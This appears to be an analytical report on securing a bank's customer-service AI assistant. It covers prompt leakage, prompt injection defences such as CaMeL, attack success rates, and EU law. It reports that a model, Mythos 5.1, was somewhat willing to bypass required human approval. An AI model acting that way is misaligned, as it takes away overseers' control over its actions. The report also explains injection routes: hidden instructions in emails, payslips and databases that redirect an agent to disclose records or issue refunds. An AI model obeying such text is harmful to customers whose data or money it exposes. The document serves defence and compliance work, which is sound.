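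Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* points out that the experiment doesn't show that every supplier leaks prompts. A bank that contracts directly with a large model developer has fewer companies to worry about than a programmer using a marketplace. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* recommends choosing hosts by name, never putting live credentials in prompts, and planting fake credentials that trigger an alarm if someone uses them. It also warns that software that removes keys from prompts won't catch other sensitive data, which for the bank includes most of what customers write about.

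A supplier can also leak logs through carelessness. 302.ai, another intermediary, left 17.6 million files in publicly accessible storage, including more than 144,000 chat logs. Some came from a manufacturer's customer support chatbot, according to Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files*. The researchers who found the files had no evidence that anyone malicious had downloaded them, and 302.ai has since taken them offline.

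### Memorised training data

A model can sometimes reproduce text from its training data, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct some of that data by querying the model repeatedly. Security researchers call this model inversion. SC Media's *Leaky chatbots* reports that an audit by Truffle Security found over 12,000 live keys and other credentials in public datasets used to train models. This is good evidence that secrets get into training data, but it doesn't show that attackers have extracted them from a model. Attackers could also have found these credentials directly in the public datasets.

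The bank's assistant retrieves account records when it needs them, so the model does not have to be trained on them. This is safer because a retrieval system can block access to a record, but nobody can set permissions on what a model has memorised. A model could still memorise customer data if the bank trains it further on past customer emails, or if the supplier trains future models on the bank's prompts. The bank can leave customer records out of its training data, and its contract should prohibit the supplier from training on its prompts.

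### Unapproved tools and IBM's findings on access controls

Staff may paste records into a chatbot their employer hasn't approved, usually to get work done faster. SC Media cites Samsung employees who leaked sensitive semiconductor source files by using ChatGPT to debug code. Banning this is unlikely to be enough, partly because the employer doesn't know which tools people use. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* suggests looking for unapproved tools in network traffic, browser data, login records and expense claims. An approved tool that does the same job would also remove much of the temptation.

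IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) is the largest recent survey to cover unapproved AI tools. For the report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The share reporting security incidents involving unapproved AI tools rose to 43%, from 20% a year earlier. About half of those incidents led to lost or compromised data, and in about one in five the organisation paid a regulatory fine.

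Separately, 21% of the organisations reported incidents involving an AI model or application, up from 13%. Of these, 92% (about 116 of 126) lacked proper access controls for AI, such as limits based on a person's role or a second identity check at login. The comparable figure in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was 97%, but each year's study uses a different sample, so the drop may not be an improvement.

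Only 40% of organisations in the whole sample applied access controls to AI, so the 92% figure doesn't prove that missing controls caused the incidents. If both questions measured the same thing, about half of the organisations without an AI incident also lacked the controls. That is still well below 92%, although some of those organisations may have had little AI to protect.

Emerging Europe reports that the most common AI incidents were misconfigured cloud services and compromised connections to other software, at 27% each. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, puts these entry points at about one in five affected companies, so the exact share is uncertain. These incidents resemble the exposed files at 302.ai and the stolen Drift tokens more than they resemble EchoLeak. Only 46% of organisations said they secured the credentials that machines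 and agents use in AI work.

IBM paid for the study and sells the kind of security products that the findings favour. The researchers didn't select a random sample, so nobody can calculate a margin of error, and they think the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the 21% doesn't measure how common AI incidents are among organisations in general. National figures are even less reliable, because the study included only 34 organisations from Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and at the global rate about seven of them would have had an AI incident.

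The anonymous reports of prompt injection and model inversion in the table come from the survey. These breaches cost an average of $5.89 million and $6.07 million respectively, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The organisations classified the incidents themselves, and the researchers estimated the costs without using financial records. Organisations with incomplete logs may miss prompt injections, so these attacks could be more common than the named cases suggest.

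## How far can prompt injection be prevented or contained?

Nobody can yet guarantee that a language model will ignore an attacker's instructions, so a bank that runs an assistant needs both resistance, which makes the model less likely to obey the attacker, and containment, which limits the damage if the model obeys anyway. Resistance improved a lot during 2026, at least against the attacks that developers test, but it can only make a successful attack less likely. Containment can set firm limits because ordinary software enforces them, though it usually makes the assistant slower or less useful.

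### Making the model less likely to obey

Developers build some resistance into the model by training it on examples of injected text and rewarding it for continuing the original task. A bank that buys the model usually can't add much to this training.

The bank can, however, mark text from outsiders before the model reads it. Microsoft uses a marking technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A simpler technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the attacker's text doesn't come last. Both techniques still depend on the model to treat trusted and untrusted text differently, which is the weakness David C described for the National Cyber Security Centre.

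Filters check incoming text for instructions that don't belong there. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a paper on securing groups of agents, describes some that block the text and others that rewrite or mask the suspicious part. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (its published account of the model's tests) describes filters called probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Some Anthropic products also use a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

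Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both the probe and the classifier independently. This may be too optimistic for a customer-service assistant. A polite request for a plausible refund contains nothing suspicious for the probe to detect, and the refund resembles the normal work that the classifier is meant to allow. Researchers have also often broken published defences by adapting their attacks to them.

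### Limiting what a manipulated model can do

At the bank, containment could include five measures:

- Least privilege: the lookup tool opens only the account of the customer whose email the assistant is answering.
- Separation: the model that reads strangers' emails has no access to records or refunds. It passes on a short form with a request type and a payment date, and another component does the rest.
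- A fixed plan: the software settles which steps to take before any model reads the email, so the email can't add a step.
- A spending cap: the payment system refuses a refund above €200, or the 21st refund of the day.
- Human approval: a member of staff confirms an action before it takes effect.

Separation is the hardest of these to apply, because the assistant's main use is to combine a stranger's question with private records. Information flow control, a more flexible version, labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and tracks the labels as the agent works. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a permissive form that lets an agent read untrusted data but blocks specific dangerous uses of it. Microsoft's FIDES is a system of this kind.

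The survey also covers designs in which another language model writes the security policy from the user's request, so bank staff don't have to write rules for every situation. But the policy is only as reliable as the model that wrote it, so it gives a weaker guarantee than a rule in the payment system.

### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which combines several of these measures. CaMeL uses one language model to plan without seeing untrusted text and another, which has no tools, to read that text. If a clerk at the bank types "Refund the payment Ms Rossi disputes in her latest email," the first model plans the steps from the clerk's request and the second reads the email.

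1. The planning model reads the clerk's request and the list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program: find the email, extract the date and amount of the disputed payment, find that payment in Ms Rossi's account, refund it, and write to her address on file.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and fetches the email.
3. The reading model takes the email and returns only a date and an amount. If the email also contains an instruction to send out other customers' records, the reading model has no tool for doing so.
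4. The interpreter keeps a label on each value that shows where it came from and who may see it. The amount carries the label "from Ms Rossi's email", and anything the program calculates from it carries the same label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against policies that the bank has written in code. One policy might allow a refund only if the amount matches a payment in the bank's own records. If the check fails, the interpreter stops or asks a person.

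The attacker can't add a step because the planning model never receives the attacker's text. The attacker can still corrupt a value, for example by getting the reading model to return the date of a different payment. CaMeL then depends on the policies to catch the error. CaMeL also can't determine whether Ms Rossi's complaint is honest.

A bigger difficulty for the bank is that CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. That makes sense when a clerk types the request, but the bank's assistant normally works without a clerk, and the only request it receives is a stranger's email. The bank would have to write the programs itself, one for each common kind of request, and treat the whole email as untrusted data. The result would resemble an online form that a language model fills in for the customer. This is probably a good design for routine refunds, but it would work badly when a customer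 describes three problems in one message.

Agents protected by CaMeL complete somewhat fewer tasks. AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks, such as managing email and using online banking, with 629 security tests. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes this reduction as comparatively modest and reports that CaMeL gave much better security than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching or limiting the agent to a preselected set of tools. The seven-point gap was measured with 2025 models and may be different now. It also doesn't reflect the work of keeping the policies up to date as the bank's products change.

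*Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines systems in which several agents work together. In its main example, an attacker hides instructions in a database, and the injection then spreads from one agent to another. This is a problem for CaMeL's basic idea, because a second agent that treats a message from the first as a trusted request may write its program from text that an attacker has influenced. A bank that splits its assistant into an email agent and a refund agent would need to pass the labels between them along with the message.

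### Attack success rates in 2026

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 is unusually detailed about prompt injection. For most tests, it reports the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The safeguards in the last column are probes, and the browser test also uses a tool-call classifier.

| Test | How the attacker works | Attempts | Without these safeguards | With them |
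|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1,804 fixed attacks that had worked on several models | 1 or 15 | 0.1% after 1, 1.0% after 15 | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Software that practised on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, same 40 scenarios | A stronger version with longer, more varied training | 200 per scenario | 56.87%, 38 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 scenarios |
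| Operating a computer by its screen, 14 scenarios | Software that practised on the test cases | 200 per scenario | 0.07%, 2 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios |
| Browsing, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 per scenario | 2.64%, 10 scenarios | 0%, no scenarios |

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, built the benchmark with developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Anthropic wrote the browser test itself.

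The results depend on the attacker as much as on the model. When Claude Opus 5 came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran inside Anthropic's own software. In the later coding tests, the older attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts, and the stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% on the same scenarios. Probes cut the higher figure to 18.21%. Coding and browsing are different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable. Anthropic also considers the stronger attacker to have far better conditions than a real one, since a criminal can't normally practise on the target and repeated attempts risk discovery. But the jump between the two attackers shows that a low success rate in tests can be a poor guide to attacks that haven't been tried yet.

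Fable 5.1's coding results also depend heavily on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a safeguard against cyber misuse flags a request. In the test with the weaker attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fallbacks to Opus 4.8 were much rarer in tool-use scenarios, at under 10%, so a customer-service assistant would probably see few of them. Still, a bank should ask its supplier which models can answer its requests and test all of them.

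The bank's assistant reads text and calls tools. None of Anthropic's adaptive tests, in which the attacker learns from earlier attempts, closely matches this setup. The nearest match is the tool-use part of the Gray Swan benchmark, where the attack success rate was 0.0% within 15 attempts. This result is encouraging, but the benchmark uses fixed attacks, which Anthropic warns can give "a false sense of security".

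Newer models continue the trend, with some exceptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick and repetitive work, largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. But it did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). A bank drawn to the cheapest model because it handles thousands of emails a day should compare the saving with the extra risk for its own task.

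The choice of supplier can matter much more. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan's public tracker, which Gray Swan says it funds itself. The chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia, with Claude models close behind Gemini. Open models were generally more vulnerable. A bank that hosts an open model itself to keep customers' emails from reaching a supplier may therefore be more exposed to prompt injection.

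OpenAI's own figures are harder to use. According to VentureBeat, its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score for resistance to known attacks on connectors. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a competitor's figure for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. Opus 5's rate was 4.8% on a later, larger version of the same benchmark, so figures from different versions aren't comparable.

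### What happens over many attempts

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that every attempt fails. With *p* at 1% and 200 attempts, this is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so P is about 87%. If better training and filters cut *p* to 0.1%, P falls to about 18%. Although this helps, the attacker can still get an even chance of success by sending about 693 emails instead of 69, which costs almost nothing.

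In Anthropic's results, repeated attacks succeeded less often than the independence assumption predicts. With probes on, 2.05% of the older attacker's attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts that 200 attempts would break about 98% of scenarios, or 39 of the 40, but the attacker broke 18. The formula also overestimates the success rate against an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that a single attack in a screen-based test succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, when the formula predicts near certainty.

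The formula overestimates P because successful attacks are concentrated among certain assistants. Suppose half of all assistants are immune to an attack, and each attempt against the other half succeeds 2% of the time. The average *p* is 1%, so the formula puts P at about 87% after 200 attempts. But those attempts would compromise almost all of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, so P is actually about 49%. The lower figure should not much reassure a bank that runs one assistant, because it may not know which half that assistant is in.

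Real attackers and defenders also change the odds as they go. An attacker who sees which wording nearly worked can raise *p* with each attempt, and one who succeeds can send the same text again. A bank that notices 50 strange emails from one sender can block that sender. The formula is therefore useful mainly for showing that a small *p* doesn't mean a small risk, and much less useful for predicting when an attack will succeed.

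### Refunds have a ceiling, but records don't

The payment system enforces the bank's €4,000 daily limit on refunds even if the model follows every injected instruction, so the limit doesn't depend on *p*.

A lower *p* still reduces the expected loss. If an attacker sends 200 emails in a day and, in the worst case, one success is enough to trigger all 20 refunds, the formula gives an expected loss of about €3,500 when *p* is 1% and about €700 when it is 0.1%. If each success yields only one refund, the expected losses are €400 and €40. All four figures depend on assumptions about the attacker that the bank can't check, but the €4,000 maximum doesn't, as long as the payment system counts refunds correctly and the model can't change the limit.

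The daily ceiling covers only the refunds themselves, not the cost of investigating them. An attacker who uses up the day's 20 refunds also prevents honest customers from getting theirs automatically. The bank can lower the ceiling further by allowing fewer or smaller automatic refunds, but this sends more customers to staff.

The assistant in the example has no equivalent limit on the records it reads. If its lookup tool can open any account, one successful injection could expose as many records as the tool can fetch before somebody notices. At one lookup a second, that would be 3,600 records an hour. Lowering *p* from 1% to 0.1% makes this less likely, but a successful injection could still expose just as many records.

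The bank could add a limit, such as one account per email and a few hundred lookups a day. This would help, but a cap on records works less well than a cap on money, because the bank can repay €4,000 but nobody can take back a disclosed medical expense or home address. The cap also wouldn't stop an attacker who wants to find one particular person, since that takes only one lookup.

Restricting each lookup to the sender's own records and each reply to the address on file works better, because the protection does not depend on *p*. The bank then has to protect the identity check, since an attacker who takes over a customer's email account would pass it.

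### When human approval works

Human approval can help with actions that ordinary code can't judge, but its value depends on how many bad actions the reviewer catches. If *p* is 1% and reviewers catch nine in ten of the refunds that an attacker induces, the chance that an attempt produces a bad refund falls to 0.1%. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one loss falls from 87% to 18%, as it would with a tenfold improvement in the model. If reviewers catch only one in ten, it falls only to 84%. Even one catch can help more than these figures suggest if it leads the bank to stop the attack.

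Reviewers are more likely to catch a bad refund when requests are few, the stakes are clear, and they can check the facts without relying on the model. For the bank, this means showing the reviewer the original email and the payment record next to the proposed refund. The model's summary isn't enough, because an attacker who manipulated the refund may have manipulated the summary too. The reviewer also needs time to investigate and must be able to refuse a refund without having to explain a missed target.

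The payment system, not the model, has to enforce staff approval of refunds. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass required human approval, though less willing than the earlier Mythos 5. An instruction telling the assistant to ask first is therefore a weak control, much weaker than a payment system that rejects any refund without a staff member's sign-off.

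Approval becomes a habit when almost every request is fine. If one refund request in 1,000 is malicious, a clerk who reviews 20 a day will see a malicious one about every 50 working days. A clerk who approves everything without looking will be right 99.9% of the time and will finish sooner than one who checks carefully.

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous doses and combinations of drugs. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, since software often warns about harmless combinations, but frequent irrelevant warnings teach people to dismiss the important ones as well. The same could happen with CaMeL if its policies are too strict and it keeps asking staff to approve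 ordinary steps.

The bank can limit the number of approvals by requiring them only for larger refunds. If staff must review every refund above €50, the most an attacker can take without their approval falls from €4,000 to €1,000 a day. Attackers who learn the threshold will request refunds just below it, but they still can't take more than €1,000 a day this way.

Approving replies is harder than approving refunds. A clerk who reads 200 drafts a day may not notice that an account balance belongs to somebody else, and some leaks aren't visible in the text. In EchoLeak, loading an image in the answer was enough to send the data out, so a reviewer who opened the draft in the same program would have triggered the leak. Code that removes outside images and checks that the account number belongs to the recipient would be more reliable.

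A bank that relies on reviewers to approve refunds should also test how often they catch malicious ones. Each month, it could add a few fake malicious refunds to the queue, without telling the reviewers which ones, and count how many they reject. If they reject few, the bank should treat the refunds they approve as automatic when it sets the daily cap.

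## What does the law require if prompt injection cannot be ruled out?

EU law requires a bank's security to be appropriate to the risk, but doesn't require it to rule out prompt injection. Under the GDPR, the bank must also be able to show that its security was appropriate. So a weakness that nobody can remove from the model doesn't make the assistant unlawful, but the bank still has to use the protections that do work, such as a lookup tool that opens only the sender's account.

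Four laws set the general duties. Their standards sound alike, but they bind different organisations and start on different dates.

| Law | Who must comply | Standard | Does it reach the bank's assistant? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Controllers and processors | Measures "appropriate" to the risk to people | Yes | 25 May 2018 |
| NIS2, Article 21 | Essential and important entities | "Appropriate and proportionate" measures | No, because DORA applies to banks instead | 18 October 2024, through national laws |
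| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Resilience to manipulation, through solutions "appropriate" to the circumstances and risks | Only if it does something high-risk, such as scoring creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| CRA, Annex I | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | "Appropriate" security and no known exploitable vulnerabilities | Probably not if the bank builds it for its own use | 11 December 2027 |

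### What "appropriate" means under the GDPR

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to consider the state of the art, the cost of security measures, the nature and purpose of the processing, and how likely and severe harm to people could be. Its examples of measures include encryption and regular tests of whether the security works.

The relevant risk here is to the people whose data the bank holds, which limits how far the bank can rely on its own risk appetite. The bank may decide that it can afford to lose €4,000 a day in refunds, since that is mostly its own money, but it can't decide in the same way to accept the disclosure of its customers' medical payments.

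The leading case arose from a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency. Data about more than six million people appeared on the internet in 2019, and one of them sued the agency. The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in case C-340/21 (*Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*), that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the controller's measures were inadequate. The Court described the GDPR as a system for managing the risk of breaches, not for eliminating it. But it held that a controller sued for damages must prove that its measures were appropriate.

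A national court then has to examine in substance whether the controller's measures suited the risks that the processing created, given the state of the art and the cost. The Court added that an expert's report is neither always necessary nor always sufficient, so a consultant's certificate might not be enough for a bank to win.

Suppose an injected email makes a bank's assistant disclose 500 customers' records. A court would have little reason to blame the bank for using a model vulnerable to injection, because it couldn't have bought an immune one. But a rule limiting the lookup tool to the sender's account would have cost little and prevented nearly all the harm. Without that rule, the bank would struggle to call its security appropriate. If the bank had the rule and the attacker instead took over one customer's email account, the bank would have a much better case, although the court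 could still ask whether it should have checked the sender's identity more carefully.

The bank also couldn't plausibly say it had not foreseen the attack, because the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. The more widely known a weakness is, the harder it is to justify having no plan for it. The bank could also have to defend its choice of model, since attack success rates differ widely between models.

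Data protection authorities have started to issue guidance on agents. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's authority, the AEPD, published 71 pages on agents and the GDPR in February 2026. The guidance adopts a version of Meta's Rule of Two, which the bank's refund assistant breaks because it has all three of the rule's properties and nobody approves its actions. The guidance is not law, so the bank could argue that fixed limits in its payment system and lookup tool protect customers as well as a tired reviewer would. It would need evidence, though, because a Spanish court would probably start from the regulator's view.

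The same guidance treats an agent's memory as a particular danger. An operator should keep memory separate between users and purposes, limit how long the agent retains it, and be able to erase a person's data from it. The bank therefore has good reason to give the assistant no memory between conversations unless it clearly needs one.

### The same assistant under NIS2

If an energy company or a hospital ran the same assistant, Article 21 of NIS2 would require it to manage the risks to its systems and to "prevent or minimise" the impact of incidents on the people who use its services. This wording supports containment, because an operator can minimise the impact of an attack that it failed to prevent. Operators must also consider weaknesses specific to each direct supplier, so an energy company would have to consider those of the hosted model's provider.

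An operator that finds it doesn't comply must correct the problem without undue delay. This duty begins as soon as a test shows the assistant opening strangers' records, even if no attacker has found the flaw.

### When Article 15 of the AI Act applies

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It doesn't name prompt injection, but an email that redirects an assistant seems to be such an attempt. For attacks specific to AI, providers must take measures, where appropriate, "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" them. The last four duties cover attacks that get past prevention. Article 9 also allows for some residual risk, which the provider must judge acceptable.

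Most customer-service assistants fall outside these requirements. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act does list evaluating a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, unless the purpose is to detect fraud.

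The bank's assistant would become a high-risk system, even with the same model and tools, if the bank let it read loan applications and rate each applicant's ability to repay. An applicant could then hide an instruction in a payslip to improve the rating, and Article 15 would require the bank, as provider, to have dealt with that possibility. The bank would also become the provider if it bought a ready-made customer-service assistant and used it for this purpose. Nannini and colleagues note that anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

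An assistant that only sorts payslips into a loan officer's file might qualify for the Act's exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and summarizing an applicant's spending habits could easily count as profiling. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before it markets the system or puts it into service, and the Digital Omnibus on AI left that duty in place.

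The duties for credit scoring were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In the Omnibus, the European Union attributed the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. It also kept an exemption for high-risk systems already in service on the start date, which have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

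A bank could therefore launch a credit-scoring assistant in November 2027 and avoid Article 15 until the assistant's design changes significantly. The European Union did not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as such a change, but a new model can change every output and how the system responds to attacks. Suppliers replace their models often, so the exemption may not last long, and a bank would be unwise to rely on it. The GDPR would apply to the assistant throughout.

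### The draft standard for AI cybersecurity

Providers will eventually be able to follow a harmonised standard for Article 15's cybersecurity rules. If the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, published a draft, prEN 18282, in May 2026 under the title *Artificial intelligence*.

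The draft states that nobody can fully eliminate AI-specific cybersecurity risks, and that it doesn't guarantee protection against all attacks. It aims for "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation" in line with the state of the art. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This is close to the GDPR's approach and lets a provider comply without claiming to have solved prompt injection.

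The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but its clause on threats to generative models is only about a page long, while the clauses on poisoned data and poisoned models each have separate parts on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. It may not give a bank the detailed instructions it wants for an email assistant. The testing chapter looks more useful because it covers red-team tests, assumptions about what an attacker knows, events that should trigger new tests, and criteria for passing.

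The public enquiry on the draft ran until 15 July 2026, according to the German standards body DIN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A formal vote would normally follow. But CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced a temporary measure to speed up AI standards, which allows a draft to be published directly after a positive enquiry, with any comments held for the next version. Nannini and colleagues report that the measure covers six of the most delayed drafts, with a target of late 2026. If prEN 18282 is one of them, its first published version could look much like the May draft.

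Following the draft gives the bank no legal presumption today. The draft is still a sensible source of evidence, even for an assistant that isn't high-risk, because the standards bodies wrote that it can also apply to such systems.

### Known exploitable vulnerabilities under the CRA

The CRA's wording is the hardest to reconcile with a weakness that has no complete fix. Where the rule applies, and based on a risk assessment, a manufacturer must sell its product "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical operating conditions. Prompt injection is known, and researchers have used it against products in everyday use. Read literally, the rule might ban the sale of every agent that reads text written by strangers.

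That reading is probably too broad. The same annex starts by requiring an appropriate level of security based on the risks, which would make little sense if any general weakness in the technology kept a product off the market. It is better to distinguish a weakness shared by all language models from a specific attack route through one product, such as EchoLeak, which had a catalogue number, a working demonstration and a fix. A vendor that knew of a similar route and sold its assistant anyway would very likely break the rule. But if the model might follow instructions in a stranger's email and the vendor's software prevents those instructions from reaching data or money, the vendor could argue that no adversary can effectively use the weakness.

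No court has had to choose between these readings, because the rule doesn't apply until 11 December 2027. Nannini and colleagues found little help in the planned CRA standards, because none is specifically for AI agents and the general ones cover familiar problems such as weak authentication but not prompt injection. Thirteen of the fourteen general technical standards are due on 30 October 2027, about six weeks before manufacturers must comply. The group drafting the standard for web browsers agreed to exclude browsers with agent functions.

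According to Nannini and colleagues, a purely web-based agent may fall outside the CRA unless it forms part of software that the company distributes. The CRA also covers remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, so it might cover an assistant that customers reach through the bank's mobile app. The assistant in the example answers emails, so the CRA probably does not cover it.

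A high-risk system that meets the CRA's requirements also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The European Union repeated this rule in the Omnibus to make it easier to find. A vendor that sells a credit-scoring agent could therefore do most of the compliance work for both sets of requirements once. But if the vendor's declaration relies only on standards that leave out prompt injection, the bank that buys the agent shouldn't treat the declaration as evidence about prompt injection.

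### Are language models compatible with these duties at all?

Ludvigsen, a law scholar with a background in computer security, argues in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) that language models cannot satisfy the CRA, NIS2 or the AI Act, and that developers should sometimes not use them. The argument starts from the norms of security engineering, under which engineers should follow best practice, understand every component of a system, and never rely on secrecy for its core parts. Language models give irregular answers, and hardly anyone outside the supplier can inspect them.

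The paper is mostly about models that write or help run security software, and its argument is persuasive for those uses. If the bank let a model decide whether an email came from the account holder, the model would be acting as an access control. Ludvigsen considers even 99% accuracy too low for critical security work. At that rate, the model would get ten in every thousand decisions wrong, and attackers would look for ways to cause those errors.

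The argument is weaker for an assistant that works behind controls in ordinary software, and the statutes don't fully support it:

- Ludvigsen treats the state of the art as the primary target of Article 21 of NIS2. The directive requires operators to take it into account, along with cost and risk.
- Ludvigsen writes that everything in the first part of the CRA's Annex I requires precision, which language models can't provide. The annex requires appropriate security from the whole product, and the part that enforces access rights doesn't have to be the model.
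- Ludvigsen reads Article 15 of the AI Act as a duty to prevent attacks where appropriate. The article also includes detection, response and control.

The norm about secrecy, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, says that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows how it works. A bank would violate it by relying on attackers never learning the wording of the assistant's instructions. Buying a model that the bank can't inspect doesn't violate the principle, but it makes the norm about understanding every component hard to meet.

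Ludvigsen accepts that secondary systems around the model can help, but adds that a model supervised this heavily may cost more than having no model. That is a fair commercial objection. For routine refunds, an online form might do nearly everything the assistant does, with much less to secure.

Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about compliance, provided that the operator uses controls outside the model to limit the agent's privileges. They argue that Article 15 requires such controls for agents. They also argue that an agent should never exceed the rights of the user who gave it the task, and that its logs should separate the user's actions from the AI's.

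Article 15 doesn't prescribe any technique, so the requirement to limit an agent's privileges is an inference from the word "resilient". The inference is strong, because national cyber agencies recommend the same approach and nobody has offered an equally reliable alternative. A provider that relied on instructions alone would find it very hard to justify that choice in its documentation. However, Nannini and colleagues cite a survey which found that current defences don't stop agents from doing harm within the permissions they legitimately have. An induced refund of €150 is one example. Limiting privileges reduces the possible loss, but the bank still has to decide whether the remaining loss is acceptable.

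They also conclude, more strictly, that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" on the EU market. Drift means that the agent's behaviour moves away from what the provider assessed, for example because it accumulates memories or finds new ways to combine its tools. A provider that can't detect this drift can't show that the agent still meets the requirements on accuracy, oversight and logging.

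This claim overstated current law even when the paper appeared in April 2026, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply, and the Omnibus has since postponed them. It seems right as a forecast for December 2027, because Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's life and a provider can't demonstrate consistency without measuring it. But the conclusion depends heavily on the word "untraceable". Nannini and colleagues accept that choosing from a documented list of tools, or retrieving documents, is not a problem if the provider foresaw and tested that behaviour. A credit-scoring assistant with a fixed model version, a short list of tools and no lasting memory would give the bank far less drift to trace.

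Conformity is harder to demonstrate for systems of several agents. Nannini and colleagues write that nobody has published the methods a provider would need to demonstrate conformity for drift in these systems. This is a reason for a bank that plans to split credit scoring among agents to wait or choose a simpler design.

The law can also be read as risk-based, so that an operator may lawfully run a system with a residual risk that it has identified, documented and contained. This reading fits the statutes best. The Court of Justice read the GDPR this way, Article 9 of the AI Act refers to acceptable residual risk, and the draft standard starts from the same idea. Containment is the most demanding part, because documenting a risk doesn't reduce it. A bank that records "prompt injection: accepted" in its risk register but leaves the lookup tool with access to every account has failed to contain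 the risk and has documented that failure. The reading is weakest under the CRA, because a manufacturer that documents a working attack has shown that it knew of the vulnerability.

### What evidence the bank would need

Because the bank has to prove that its measures were appropriate, it should assemble the evidence before launch. A court or regulator will want to know what the bank knew and did at the time of the attack, and a report written afterwards can't easily show that. For the assistant, the file could contain:

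- A risk assessment that names prompt injection, lists every field that outsiders can write to, and gives the worst case for each tool and combination of tools.
- A record of the designs that the bank considered, including a version without a model, and its reasons for rejecting them.
- Tests of the limits with the model removed. A tester calls the lookup tool directly with another customer's account number and requests a 21st refund, and the software must refuse both.
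- Attack tests on the exact model and settings that the bank uses, with many attempts per scenario, repeated after each update.
- Logs that separate the actions of customers, staff and the model, with dated copies of the tool list, permissions and instructions in force at the time.
- A decision by a named senior manager to accept the remaining risk, with the reasons and a date for review.

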